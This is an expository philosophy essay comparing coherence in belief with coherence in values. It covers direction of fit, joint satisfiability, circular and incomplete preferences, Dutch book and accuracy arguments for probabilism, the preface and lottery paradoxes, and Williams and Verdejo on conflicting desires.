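# Can human values be consistent? Coherence in belief and coherence in action

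## Beliefs, values and the kinds of inconsistency

Philosophers call a person's attitudes coherent when they fit together. These attitudes include beliefs as well as wants, values, preferences and intentions, but beliefs differ from the rest. Beliefs are about the world, and there is only one actual world. Truths about it cannot contradict one another, so a person who believed only truths would have consistent beliefs without trying. Someone whose beliefs contradict one another has at least one false belief, and could in principle always move to a consistent set.

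It is less obvious that values can be consistent. A person may care about honesty and kindness, and about a career and children. No fact about the world ensures that anyone can have all of these in full, or even rank every mixture of them in one consistent order, though perhaps people can. This is a question in both ethics and decision theory, the formal study of choice, and the answer depends a good deal on what "consistent" means.

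### The attitudes

To believe something is to regard it as true. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) gives the examples of believing that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. A person can believe that Trenton is the capital without thinking about it at the time. Belief also comes in degrees, which philosophers call credences and write as numbers from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true).

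Desire is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) begins with the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, feel the urge for one if she has to wait, find the thought of tea pleasant, and judge that tea seems like a good idea. Theories of desire differ over which of these signs is essential. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. Other theories define desire by pleasure, by the way the thing seems good, or by its pull on attention. For questions of consistency, it matters more that, on most theories, the object of a desire is a state of affairs. Nora wants to drink a cup of tea fairly soon, so merely owning one would not satisfy her desire. Nobody could tell whether two desires conflict without specifying their objects this precisely.

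"Value" can mean the worth that a thing has or a person's attitude of holding it worthwhile. Here, a person's values are their attitudes about what is good or worth pursuing, which are usually more general and lasting than a passing desire. A person's desires can conflict with their values. For example, someone woken at night by a drunk in the street may want to yell at him, but may also value being civil and tolerant and so want not to act on that desire.

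To prefer tea to coffee is to rank tea above coffee, which a person can do while wanting both or neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that a preference belongs to an individual or a group, whereas "tea is better than coffee" may be meant to hold no matter who is judging. By definition, someone who prefers A to B does not also prefer B to A, and is not indifferent between them. To be indifferent is to rank two things as equally good.

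An intention involves a commitment that a desire lacks. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which people fill in as they go and which organise what they do over time. Someone can intend to write a book review, for example, before opening the book. A person can also want to do something more than any available alternative and not yet have settled on doing it, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) denies that an intention is merely the predominant desire.

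### Direction of fit

Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration of how beliefs differ from the other attitudes. A man goes round the shops with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he did. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, says that the detective corrects the mismatch by altering his list and the shopper by altering the contents of the basket.

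Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers now call direction of fit. A belief should match the world, and when it doesn't, the belief needs to change. A desire has the opposite direction of fit, since it succeeds when the world comes to match it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts most attitudes into two groups on this basis, placing suspecting and expecting with belief, and wishing and hoping with desire. John Searle generalized the idea by giving each attitude conditions of satisfaction, the conditions under which the attitude and the world fit in the appropriate direction. A belief is satisfied if it is true, and an intention is satisfied if the agent makes the world the way the intention specifies.

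A common comparison likens beliefs to statements and desires to commands. True statements about a room cannot contradict one another, because they all describe the same room as it is. But nothing about the room prevents someone from commanding both that the window be open and that it be shut.

Philosophers disagree about what the direction-of-fit metaphor literally means. Michael Smith proposed that a belief tends to disappear when its holder has a perception with the contrary content, while a desire tends to persist and to dispose its holder to change things. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, object that this account fails on either reading of "perception". If having a perception involves believing its content, Smith has explained belief in terms of belief. If a perception is a mere appearance, the account gives the wrong result in ordinary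 cases. For example, a driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot, dry road does not tend to stop believing that the road is dry. They also argue that the account misclassifies some desires. Sue, a fair-weather fan, wants her football team to win but loses that desire as soon as the team starts losing, which is how a belief should behave on Smith's account.

Sobel and Copp extend the complaint to versions on which beliefs *ought* to fit the world and the world *ought* to fit desires. These accounts therefore face some difficulty as definitions of belief and desire. But to contrast beliefs with values, we need only the weaker claim that a belief that doesn't match the world is false, while a desire that doesn't match it may have nothing wrong with it.

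Some philosophers hold that to desire something is for it to seem good. On this view, a desire, like a belief, can be correct or incorrect, depending on whether the thing really is desirable. Even if this guaranteed that correct desires are consistent in the way true beliefs are, it would not guarantee that a person could satisfy them all. For a guest at a late party, it may be true that leaving is desirable for the sake of sleep and also true that staying is desirable for the sake of fun. These truths are consistent, but the guest cannot both leave and stay.

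### Coherence in belief and coherence in action

Epistemic coherence means that a person's beliefs fit together. Outright beliefs are coherent when they could all be true at once. Degrees of belief, or credences, are coherent when they obey the laws of probability: no credence is negative, a logical truth has credence 1, and the credence that one of two mutually exclusive claims is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Someone who is 0.7 confident that it will rain and 0.4 confident that it will not breaks these laws, because the two credences should add up to 1.

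Practical coherence is the fitting together of what a person wants, values, prefers and intends, as a guide to action. It has no equally settled definition. *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023) offers one meant to cover belief and action at once. It begins with a psychological profile, a partial description of somebody's mental states at a given time, which can include the absence of a state. The profile is coherent just in case there is a logically possible world in which

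- every attitude in the profile comes out satisfied (the beliefs true, the intentions carried out), and
- the profile is still a correct description of the person's mind.

An example shows why the second condition is needed. A woman intends to officiate at a friend's wedding and believes that she will not manage it unless she now intends to get ordained, but she has no such intention. Her intention and her belief do not contradict each other, because there are possible worlds in which she officiates and the belief is true. She is incoherent because she intends to get ordained in all of those worlds, so none of them contains her mind as it actually is.

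Coherence requires only that there be some possible world, not necessarily the actual one, in which a person's beliefs are all true or their aims all achieved. A coherent set of beliefs may therefore be entirely false, and a coherent set of aims may be foolish or cruel. Coherence concerns how attitudes relate to one another, not whether each is reasonable given the person's evidence and circumstances.

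Alex Worsnip instead defines attitudes as incoherent when anyone fully aware of holding them together would be disposed to give up at least one. John Broome doubts that there is a general formula. Joint satisfiability also has difficulty with the person who thinks "I ought to apologise" but has no intention of apologising. Many philosophers count this as a plain failure of coherence, yet there is a possible world in which the belief is true and the person never apologises. *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* suggests either that this is a different kind of failing or that judging one ought to do something already involves intending to do it. Both replies are open to argument, so joint satisfiability is best treated as a good working test that may not catch every case of incoherence.

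### Four ways for values not to fit

The claim that human values are incoherent can mean at least four different things.

Inconsistency may mean that values *conflict* under actual circumstances. Verdejo (2020), in *Norms for pure desire*, discusses Bratman's example of someone who wants to play basketball today and finish a chapter today, but knows there isn't time for both. These desires pass the test of joint satisfiability, because their contents don't exclude each other and in a longer day the person would do both. To call them incoherent is to comment on circumstances as much as on values, since the world doesn't have room for everything people care about. Discovering the conflict doesn't suggest that either desire is mistaken, whereas discovering that two beliefs conflict suggests that at least one of them is. Bernard Williams made this contrast central to his account of moral conflict.

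A stronger claim is that values are *inconsistent*, meaning that no possible circumstances would satisfy them all. Verdejo's examples are Fiora, who wants a table to be round and wants it to be square, and Theresa, who wants Britain to leave the European Union and also wants it to remain. More time or money would not help either of them, because the things they want are incompatible, and anyone can recognise this without knowing how the world is.

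Whether desires merely conflict or are inconsistent can depend on how they are described. The party guest wants to stay to have fun and to leave to be rested, and on another evening, such as one with no early start the next day, she could have both. If she is described only as wanting to stay and wanting to leave, her desires seem as impossible to satisfy together as the desire for a round and square table. *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* doesn't count her as incoherent. It applies that term only to someone who wants to leave, all things considered, and also wants to stay, all things considered. A charge of inconsistency therefore depends on correctly identifying what the person ultimately wants.

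The other two failures are found in rankings. A ranking has a *gap* when a person neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Asked whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda, someone may have no answer, and "they are equally bad" may seem as wrong to her as "better" or "worse". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap by whether a person could fill them. The first kind has exactly one right answer, which the person could find with a little more information or thought. The second could be filled in several ways, with nothing to determine which the person should choose. The third cannot be filled, typically because the options differ in ways that the person cannot weigh against each other.

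Gaps in a person's ranking don't make it contradictory, since all the comparisons she does make could be correct together. Calling her values incoherent for having gaps means only that they are incomplete, and many people would not call that incoherence. Decision theorists have a particular reason to care about gaps, because completeness is one of the conditions for describing an agent's preferences by a utility function, a single scale of numbers.

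A ranking may also run in a *circle*. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, an agent chooses among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball. In each comparison, she finds the boxes equally attractive in the other two colours. Each preference is sensible enough alone, but whichever box she picks, she prefers another. Her ranking has no gaps, since she has compared every pair. It is incoherent in the sense that no list from best to worst, even with ties, would agree with all her preferences.

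These failures can occur separately. The person with the basketball game and the chapter may know that the chapter matters more, and so have a conflict but no gap. Someone who can't rank two careers may not want anything impossible. Evidence of one failure is therefore weak evidence of another, and an argument from "people feel torn" to "people have no consistent preferences" needs substantial further support.

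### Are they, could they be, ought they to be

People often confuse three further questions. One is whether human values are in fact coherent, and we can answer it by looking at what people choose and say.

Whether people's values *could* be coherent is a separate question from whether they are. In one sense they trivially could be, because a person who cared only about stamps, and always wanted more of them, would have coherent values. It is less clear whether someone could make their values coherent while keeping the usual variety of human values. This is also where values differ most from beliefs. People's actual beliefs may well be as inconsistent as their actual values, but there is a consistent set of beliefs they could hold, namely the true ones. It is not yet clear whether there is an equivalent set for values.

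Neither answer settles whether people's values *ought* to be coherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cases like the ornament boxes may show that actual people have circular preferences, but the idealised rational agents of preference logic might still have none, since the circles might come from irrationality or a lack of knowledge. Similarly, being able to make her values coherent gives a person no reason to do so unless something is wrong with leaving them as they are.

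The demand for coherence can also be more or less strict. Verdejo treats consistency in desire as one mark of rationality among others, so a person with inconsistent desires is less than fully rational on that occasion but may still be rational on the whole. The demand also need not be the same for every failure. A person who knows which of five things she likes best can choose without ranking the rest, so she could reasonably leave the other four unranked while still wanting to avoid circular preferences.

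## How far beliefs can be made consistent

Truths cannot contradict one another, so there is a consistent set of beliefs for anyone to aim at. But people have limited evidence and time for finding out what is true, and they hold most of their opinions with less than full confidence. It isn't obvious why incoherence is a fault in such people, or whether they should always remove it.

### Full beliefs

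The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives an example of inconsistent full, or outright, beliefs in which someone believes both that George Eliot wrote more than six novels and that she wrote fewer than four. At least one of these beliefs is false, but people often have false beliefs, and we don't usually call them irrational for it.

The entry explains the difference with a scoring system. A true belief scores R points, a false belief loses W points, and suspending judgement scores nothing. Suppose error matters more than truth, so W is greater than R. Someone who believes both claims about Eliot scores at best R − W, when one of them is true. If Eliot wrote five novels, both are false and the score is −2W. Both totals are below zero, so having no opinion on either claim would be better however many novels Eliot wrote. The believer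 can work this out without knowing anything about Eliot, which is not true of an ordinary mistake. The argument depends on W being greater than R, because if R were greater, believing both claims would score above zero when one of them was true.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

The equivalent fault in credences is breaking the laws of probability. For example, someone who is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't has credences that add up to 1.2 instead of 1.

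The oldest argument that this is a mistake concerns betting. A bet that pays 1 if it rains is worth 0.60 to her, and so is a bet that pays 1 if it stays dry. She is therefore willing to buy both for 1.20. Exactly one will pay out, so she gets back 1 and loses 0.20 whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. If her credences had been 0.6 and 0.2, a bookmaker could have bought both bets from her for 0.80 and collected 1. At 0.6 and 0.4, she would pay 1 for the pair and get 1 back.

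The Dutch book argument goes back to Frank Ramsey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that he mentioned it only in passing, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant it to show. The argument assumes that a person will bet at the odds her credences suggest and that she values money in proportion to its amount. Someone who never gambles would lose nothing. In 1979, Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara made the more basic objection that losing money has no bearing on whether a person's beliefs are true.

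Brian Skyrms replied that the bets only illustrate a fault that exists without them. Owning both bets is the same as owning a guaranteed payment of 1, yet she values the pair at 1.20 and the payment at 1, so she values the same thing differently under two descriptions. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, agrees with this reading of the argument, which he says shows that "probabilistically inconsistent beliefs breed logically inconsistent preferences." He adds that this still places the fault in her preferences, not her beliefs.

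This is a serious limitation if we want to contrast beliefs with values. If incoherent beliefs were bad only because they lead to incoherent preferences, we would first need to know why incoherent preferences are bad. The usual answer is the money pump, a similar argument about trades that is at least as controversial.

### Accuracy

Joyce's own argument is based on accuracy rather than money or preferences. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if the claim is false. One way to measure inaccuracy is to square each credence's distance from the correct value and add up the results. The meteorologist George Brier proposed a version of this measure for scoring weather forecasts.

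| Credence in rain, in no rain | Squared error if it rains | Squared error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |

In either case, the person at 60% and 60% has an error of 0.52, while someone at 50% and 50% has an error of 0.50 and so is closer to the truth. The incoherent person can work this out before looking out of the window.

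A graph with her credence in rain on one axis and her credence in no rain on the other shows why this is no accident. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent credences are the points on the straight line between them. Her own credences, at (0.6, 0.6), lie off this line. The nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras' theorem, moving there reduces her squared distance from each end by the squared length of the move, which is 0.02. Bruno de Finetti proved the general result that, for any finite number of propositions, the coherent credences are the weighted averages of the ways the world could be, and a person with any other credences can move closer to all of those ways at once. No such move is available to someone whose credences are already coherent.

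The result depends on the measure of error. If we add up the plain distances without squaring them, the people at 60/60 and 50/50 both score 1.00. But plain distance rewards people for exaggerating, which is a good reason to reject it. Someone who is 60% confident of rain would expect an error of 0.48 from that credence and only 0.40 from being certain of rain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the result holds for every continuous measure on which a person with coherent credences always expects those credences to do best.

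Joyce originally defended different conditions on measures of accuracy. In *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, Maher argues that two of them are implausible and that Joyce's argument fails without them. The later versions avoid those conditions, though a critic can still ask why accuracy should be measurable by a number.

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised a problem about evidence. Suppose someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Some other credences would be more accurate than hers however the coin lands, but adopting any of them would mean abandoning 0.7 for heads, which her evidence supports. It seems odd to call her irrational for keeping it. A natural reply is that the same evidence supports 0.3 for tails, so she would do better to change that credence instead, although this would make her less accurate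 if the coin landed tails. The accuracy argument therefore shows that her credences are faulty, but not which coherent credences she should adopt.

Despite these difficulties, the accuracy argument supports the contrast with values in a way that the Dutch book argument cannot. It depends on how far beliefs are from the truth, not on what the believer gains, so it applies even to someone who has no interest in money and never acts on her opinions. In *Accuracy, Logic and Degree of Belief*, Williams considers it a plausible explanation of why consistency is worth caring about.

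### Agreement from shared evidence

Coherence allows people to hold very different beliefs. One person can coherently give a coin an 11% chance of landing heads while another gives it 89%. If there is a fact of the matter, we might hope that evidence would bring their estimates together.

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under certain conditions, two people with different initial credences should each be certain that their opinions will merge. Merging means that the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event will shrink towards zero. The two people must agree at the start about which events have probability zero, see the same endless stream of observations, and update by conditioning. When someone who updates this way learns E, her new credence in X is her old credence in X and E together, divided by her old credence in E.

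QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, simulates the sceptic and the optimist watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their predictions for the next toss differ by about one percentage point. Their largest disagreement about the whole endless future falls more slowly, from 0.99 to 0.23. (Strictly, a different theorem explains this example, because both people began by giving probability zero to a bias of exactly 65%.)

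The condition about probability zero is essential. If one person is certain that a coin is fair and another is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time, no run of tosses will change either person's mind. Suppose instead that Quinn is certain the coin is fair, while Pat thinks it could be fair or biased. Quinn should be certain that they will come to agree, since tosses of a fair coin would persuade Pat. Pat should be less sure, because if the coin is biased, Quinn will never change her mind.

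Even people who agree about what is possible may fail to converge. The theorem assumes that probabilities add up across infinitely many separate possibilities, which some accounts of rational belief don't require. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) point out that without this assumption, people can satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference, begin with compatible opinions and still disagree persistently. People also see different evidence, and only a finite amount of it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect agreement by any particular date, but it does show that differences in starting opinion needn't last, provided nobody has ruled out too much in advance.

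### The preface and the lottery

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson 1965) describes a case in which a rational person may not always remove incoherence. An author believes every claim in his new book. Readers have always found mistakes in his earlier books, so he also believes, and says in the preface, that at least one claim in the new book is false. Both attitudes seem sensible, but his beliefs cannot all be true, because if every claim in the book is true, the belief in the preface is false.

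For example, suppose the book contains 300 claims, and he is 99% confident of each and regards them as independent. His credence that they are all true should be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so he should be about 95% confident that the book contains an error.

Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox has the same structure, but its facts are harder to dispute. Exactly one of 1,000 tickets will win. Someone who believes whatever is at least 99% likely will believe of each ticket that it will lose, and will also believe that one of them will win. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a large enough lottery recreates the problem for any threshold short of certainty.

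The scoring system for full beliefs makes this more uncomfortable. Suppose that a true belief scores R and a false one scores −9R. Believing something then has a positive expected score whenever its probability is above 90%. Someone who believes of each of the 1,000 tickets that it will lose is right 999 times and wrong once, for a total of 990R, whereas suspending judgement on every ticket would score zero. So the reasoning that ruled out the two beliefs about George Eliot supports this larger set, even though the person knows that one of the beliefs is false. With these scores, a set of beliefs that cannot all be true is certain to score below zero only if it has fewer than ten members.

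Philosophers have responded in several ways:

- Kyburg gave up the principle that someone who rationally believes two things should also believe their conjunction. The author may then believe every claim separately without believing that the whole book is true. He never has to believe an outright contradiction, although his beliefs still cannot all be true.
- Others treat credences as basic. Being 99% confident of each claim and 5% confident of all of them together is perfectly coherent, so on this view the trouble comes from forcing graded opinions into "believe" and "don't believe".
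- A third response denies that the author should flatly believe there are errors in his book. He should only think it very likely. This is hard to extend to the lottery, where everyone knows that one ticket will win.

In 1965, Makinson tentatively suggested that each of the preface author's beliefs is rational but the set of them is not, so the author must change something. Makinson admitted that this result might be unwelcome, and it is, because the author has no idea which claim to drop. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), Makinson accepted that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and looked for criteria for when a person may reasonably keep them.

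Treating credences as basic seems the most satisfying of these responses, but it doesn't make full beliefs consistent, and people can hardly do without full beliefs. It is probably best to accept that a careful person with many full beliefs will often have some that are inconsistent, and will be right not to drop any just to make the set consistent. There can still be a consistent set to aim at. If someone told the author which claim was false, he would drop it and lose nothing he cared about, whereas a person who discovers that two of her desires conflict may have to give up something she still wants.

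### The cost of checking

Even a person determined to be consistent would struggle to find out whether she was. The obvious method is to try every combination of true and false for the basic claims her beliefs are about, looking for one that makes all her beliefs true. With 10 basic claims there are 1,024 combinations. With 100 there are about 10³⁰, and a computer checking a billion per second would need around 40 trillion years.

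Cleverer methods exist, but probably none is always quick. Checking whether beliefs about such basic claims are consistent is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check. A famous conjecture holds that no method can solve all such problems in a reasonable time, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes it as unproved.

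Credences are no easier to make consistent. A Bayesian network is a diagram that makes a large body of probabilities manageable by recording only which facts depend directly on which others. Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that calculating probabilities from such a network is NP-hard. Three years later, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that accepting approximate answers doesn't remove the difficulty in general. CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* concludes that the only solution is to simplify the problem.

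A bookmaker trying to avoid a Dutch book has the same problem. A reader's comment on *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines someone selling n bets, each costing 1 and paying n + 1. A customer who buys them all spends n and comes out ahead if even one wins, so the seller is sure to lose if at least one must logically win. When the bets are on complicated combinations of events, working out whether one must win can be as hard as checking a long formula for every possible combination of true and false.

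These results concern the worst case, and many everyday inconsistencies are easy to spot. Still, the results make it implausible that rationality requires complete consistency from beings with limited time and memory. Drawing on how human memory works, Cherniak (1983) argued for a theory of minimal rather than ideal rationality, in which a rational person must make some of the inferences open to her, starting with the easy ones, but need not make them all. *The Universality of Logic* argues that certain logical abilities belong to every rational creature, so even minimal rationality may require them.

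### A consistent target

A person can be coherent and still know very little. Suriname's flag has one star, but someone who gives no credence to one star, 50% to two and 50% to three is coherent, despite having ruled out the truth. Becoming coherent also doesn't always make a person more accurate. If it rains, the coherent forecaster in the table who gives 10% to rain and 90% to no rain has an error of 1.62, about three times that of the incoherent person who gives 60% to each. For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every case, but many other coherent sets do worse in some cases.

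There are also odd cases in which nobody can hold the true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mind reader who controls whether a claim is true and wants to thwart someone. If she is more than 50% confident of the claim, he makes it false, and otherwise he makes it true. The one exception is an incoherent pair of credences, 0.8 in the claim and 0.1 in its negation, which he rewards by making the claim true. She can have coherent credences, but none will be fully accurate, because forming an opinion changes the facts. Most things people have beliefs about, such as the number of stars on a flag, don't change in response to those beliefs.

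The claim that beliefs can be coherent is therefore modest. The true answers to any set of factual questions are consistent with one another, and credences of 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood obey the laws of probability. The answers themselves don't prevent one person from believing them all, except where believing something would make it false. The claim would be true even if nobody had ever held a fully consistent set of beliefs or could have recognised one.

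## Conflicting desires

Someone who discovers that two of her desires clash is in a different position from someone who discovers that two of her beliefs do. Bernard Williams, in *Problems of the Self*, reprinted the essay that made this contrast well known, "Ethical Consistency" (1965). His eventual subject was conflict between obligations, which he thought more like conflict between desires than conflict between beliefs. But he began with three claims about belief and desire that we can test separately:

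- Discovering that two beliefs cannot both be true tends to weaken at least one of them.
- Discovering that two desires cannot both be satisfied does not, in itself, weaken either.
- Someone who rejects a belief no longer has it, whereas a desire that she decides against may survive, sometimes as regret.

### What the discovery changes

Williams illustrates a clash between beliefs with a man who thinks that a certain politician became a minister in October 1964 and that the same politician is a Conservative. The two beliefs don't contradict each other by themselves, but no Conservative became a minister that month. Once the man learns this, he is under pressure to drop one of them. To believe something is to believe that it is true, so accepting that two beliefs cannot both be true is already a step towards giving one up.

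The same is true of degrees of belief. Suppose he was 80% confident of each claim and treated them as independent, so he was 64% confident of both. When he learns that they exclude each other, he has to rule out that 64%. Of the remaining 36%, each claim is true in 16%, so his confidence in each should fall to 16/36, or about 44%. Anyone who was certain of neither claim and thought there was some chance that both were true should likewise become less confident of each.

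The fall in confidence can be tiny. The author in the preface paradox was 99% confident of each of 300 independent claims. If he learned for certain that his book contained an error, he should still be about 98.95% confident of each. Williams's first claim is therefore compatible with the preface paradox, but only if it means that finding a clash among beliefs weakens them. It doesn't follow that a person must always abandon one.

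Williams illustrates conflicting desires with a man who is thirsty and lazy, sitting comfortably with his drinks out of reach. Realising that he can't both stay put and have a drink doesn't make him any less thirsty or any keener to get up. If someone brought him a drink, he would have everything he wanted. Wanting a drink doesn't involve believing that he will get one, so learning that he won't doesn't contradict the desire.

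People sometimes stop wanting what they can't have, like the fair-weather fan who loses interest as soon as her team is behind. Williams can allow for this because he says only that the discovery doesn't weaken a desire by itself. And when a desire fades like this, the person hasn't corrected a mistake. His second claim is therefore easier to defend as a claim about whether the discovery counts against a desire than as a prediction of how people will feel.

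Williams thinks that clashes between desires can be harmful. Desires aim at satisfaction, so a rational person makes some effort to avoid frustrating them, and may discourage a desire that repeatedly conflicts with others. How far she goes is largely up to her. Some ancient moralists recommended wanting as little as possible, but Williams objects that a person who does this to make their life coherent may fail to have a life at all.

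This is why the scoring argument against contradictory beliefs doesn't carry over easily to desires. That argument assumed that avoiding error matters more than gaining truth, so having no opinion is better than having two contradictory ones. An equivalent argument would assume that avoiding frustration matters more than gaining satisfaction, so the thirsty man should want neither the drink nor the chair. But he would then no longer care about two things he could have enjoyed. Williams admits that belief has a partial parallel, because someone could also avoid error by believing almost nothing. Still, if she does form beliefs about a subject, the facts determine what she should believe. Nothing similar determines which desires to keep, unless some things are desirable regardless of what anyone wants.

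### Regret as evidence

When people decide that a belief is untrue, they normally stop holding it. Some do say "I know it's false, but I can't help believing it", and Williams treats such cases as possible but peculiar. But it is quite normal for a desire to outlast a decision against it. The desire may turn into a desire for something similar or, if the chance to satisfy it has gone for good, into regret.

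One objection is that people also regret losing beliefs. A scientist may be sorry to give up a favourite theory, and a father may have to abandon the belief that his son survived a shipwreck. Williams replies that the belief alone never explains this regret. The father grieves because he wanted his son to be alive, and someone who believed the same of a stranger might give up the belief without regret. By contrast, wanting something is enough to explain why a person is sorry to have missed it.

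The reply is convincing, but regret is easy to over-interpret. A person can feel regret because she suspects she chose badly, and then it is rather like discovering an error. Regret supports Williams's view only when she is confident that she chose well and still minds what she lost. Regret also doesn't show that a desire was worth having. Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, describe a recovering addict who wants to take drugs, wants not to, and judges that it would be best not to. If he later regrets refusing the drugs, his desire has survived, but nobody would conclude that he ought to have kept it.

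### Whether a desire can be irrational

David Hume wrote that it is "not contrary to reason" for someone to care more about a scratched finger than about the end of the world. Philosophers who follow him hold that no rational norms apply to desires themselves. We can criticise a desire that is based on a false or unreasonable belief, such as wanting to take an umbrella after misreading the forecast, but the fault lies in the belief. Humeans can still say that people ought to want good things. They deny only that having one desire can, by itself, make it irrational to have another.

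Verdejo argues against this view with the example of Theresa, who wants Britain to leave the European Union and also wants it to remain. She is well informed and can give good reasons for either desire, but her friends have stopped taking her seriously on the subject, and Verdejo thinks they are right. He argues that coherence is generally a mark of rationality, so we should expect the same for desires unless someone shows why they are an exception.

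Verdejo supports this by considering what it takes to have a desire. If someone says that she wants a wall to be green but doesn't want it to have any colour, we doubt she understands what she is saying. Having a desire thus seems to require respecting some basic relations between its content and other contents. He concludes that a person ought not to want something and want its opposite at the same time. The principle doesn't specify which desire to give up, and it applies only to contents that the person has in mind and understands clearly.

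The example of the wall shows that desires depend on understanding, but this gives limited support to the principle about opposites. Theresa is torn partly because she fully understands what leaving and remaining would involve. Verdejo also proposes that someone should want two things separately if and only if she wants them together. This seems too strong, because a diner can want the cake and want the ice cream without wanting to have both.

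Verdejo defends the principle about opposites against several proposed counterexamples. Neil Sinhababu describes someone who wants to stay single and also wants to marry George Clooney, and he sees nothing wrong with her having both desires. Verdejo replies that if Clooney proposed and asked whether she wanted to marry him, she couldn't reasonably answer both that she does and that she doesn't. She should say that she has reasons on both sides and hasn't worked out what she wants.

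But a proposal calls for a single decision, so it is a poor test of what she wants before she has decided. "Part of me does" would be an honest and informative answer about her desires, but it wouldn't tell Clooney whether she accepts. The example suggests that she shouldn't have two opposite *overall* preferences, which is a weaker conclusion than Verdejo's.

Another case comes from John Williams (not the Williams who made the argument about regret). Casanova enjoys a seduction more when there are obstacles, so he wants a kiss and also wants the woman to refuse it. Verdejo replies that Casanova wants a refusal now and a kiss later, so the desires belong to different times. This fits some versions of the story, but if Casanova didn't want the kiss now, a refusal would frustrate no desire and so wouldn't thrill him. *Ambivalent desires and the problem with reduction* (2010) makes a similar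 point about wanting a challenge for its own sake, which it treats as a central example of desires that conflict in every possible world.

### Wanting something in so far as

The usual way to make such desires consistent is to describe them more carefully. Someone may want a rose for its scent but also want to avoid it because of its thorns. What she wants is the scent without the thorns, so a thornless rose would satisfy her completely. Bernard Williams thought that many mixtures of desire and aversion are like this. Removing the thorns wouldn't satisfy her wish to avoid the rose, but it would remove the reason for that wish, and she would lose nothing by no longer having it.

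One version of this approach makes the desires conditional. A guest at a party who has to get up early wants to stay if she can sleep late, and wants to leave if she can't. These desires never compete, since only one condition holds on any given night. But this version leaves out the conflict it was supposed to describe. She can't sleep late tomorrow, so she has no desire to stay tonight, and it is hard to see why she should feel torn now or regret leaving afterwards.

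Frank Jackson's version replaces desires with rankings. He imagines someone who would like wine with dinner but realises that it would stop him from marking logic exercises afterwards. The man ranks an evening of marking above an evening with wine, and an evening with wine above the same evening without it. This ranking is consistent, and it explains why the wine still has some appeal. But Feldman and Hazlett point out that the method works here because he has made up his mind. Someone deciding whether to have a child may both want to raise one and want not to, without ranking either life above the other, so Jackson's method attributes to her a ranking that she doesn't have.

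Describing desires carefully may also leave an inconsistency in place. The woman who wants a child may want to raise somebody from birth and also want a life in which nobody ever depends on her. These are exactly the features that attract her, but no possible life has both. Marino (2009), in *On essentially conflicting desires*, argues that such conflicts are common. In her view, desires are inconsistent when it is impossible to fulfill them all, whether or not they have the form "A" and "not A". She adds that these conflicts are no worse for a person than those that arise from circumstances.

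Someone who has time for basketball or for her chapter, but not both, will frustrate one desire whatever she does. So will the woman deciding about a child. A longer day would let the first person satisfy both desires, while nothing could do that for the second. This difference matters when a person can change her circumstances. When she can't, it is hard to see why having desires that could never be satisfied together should make her any less rational.

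Verdejo objects to one of the standard examples of ambivalence. A woman wants her friend to win a prize because she enjoys her friends' successes, but also wants her not to win because she is competing for it herself. If the friend asked, "Do you want me to win?", the answer "yes, and also no" would baffle her. Verdejo allows that such feelings may be common but counts anyone who has them as slightly less than fully rational. The example is weak for both sides, since a shared prize might satisfy everybody. The decision about the child is harder for Verdejo, because clearer thinking would not remove the woman's confusion in that case, if it is confusion.

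Feldman and Hazlett give a positive argument that her desires are appropriate. They assume that it is fitting to want something if and only if it is good, and that when something is bad, it is good for it not to happen. The same thing can be both good and bad. A holiday in Norway, for example, can be good because it is pleasant and bad because it is expensive, so it can be fitting both to want to take it and to want not to take it. Truth differs from goodness here, because a claim and its negation can't both be true.

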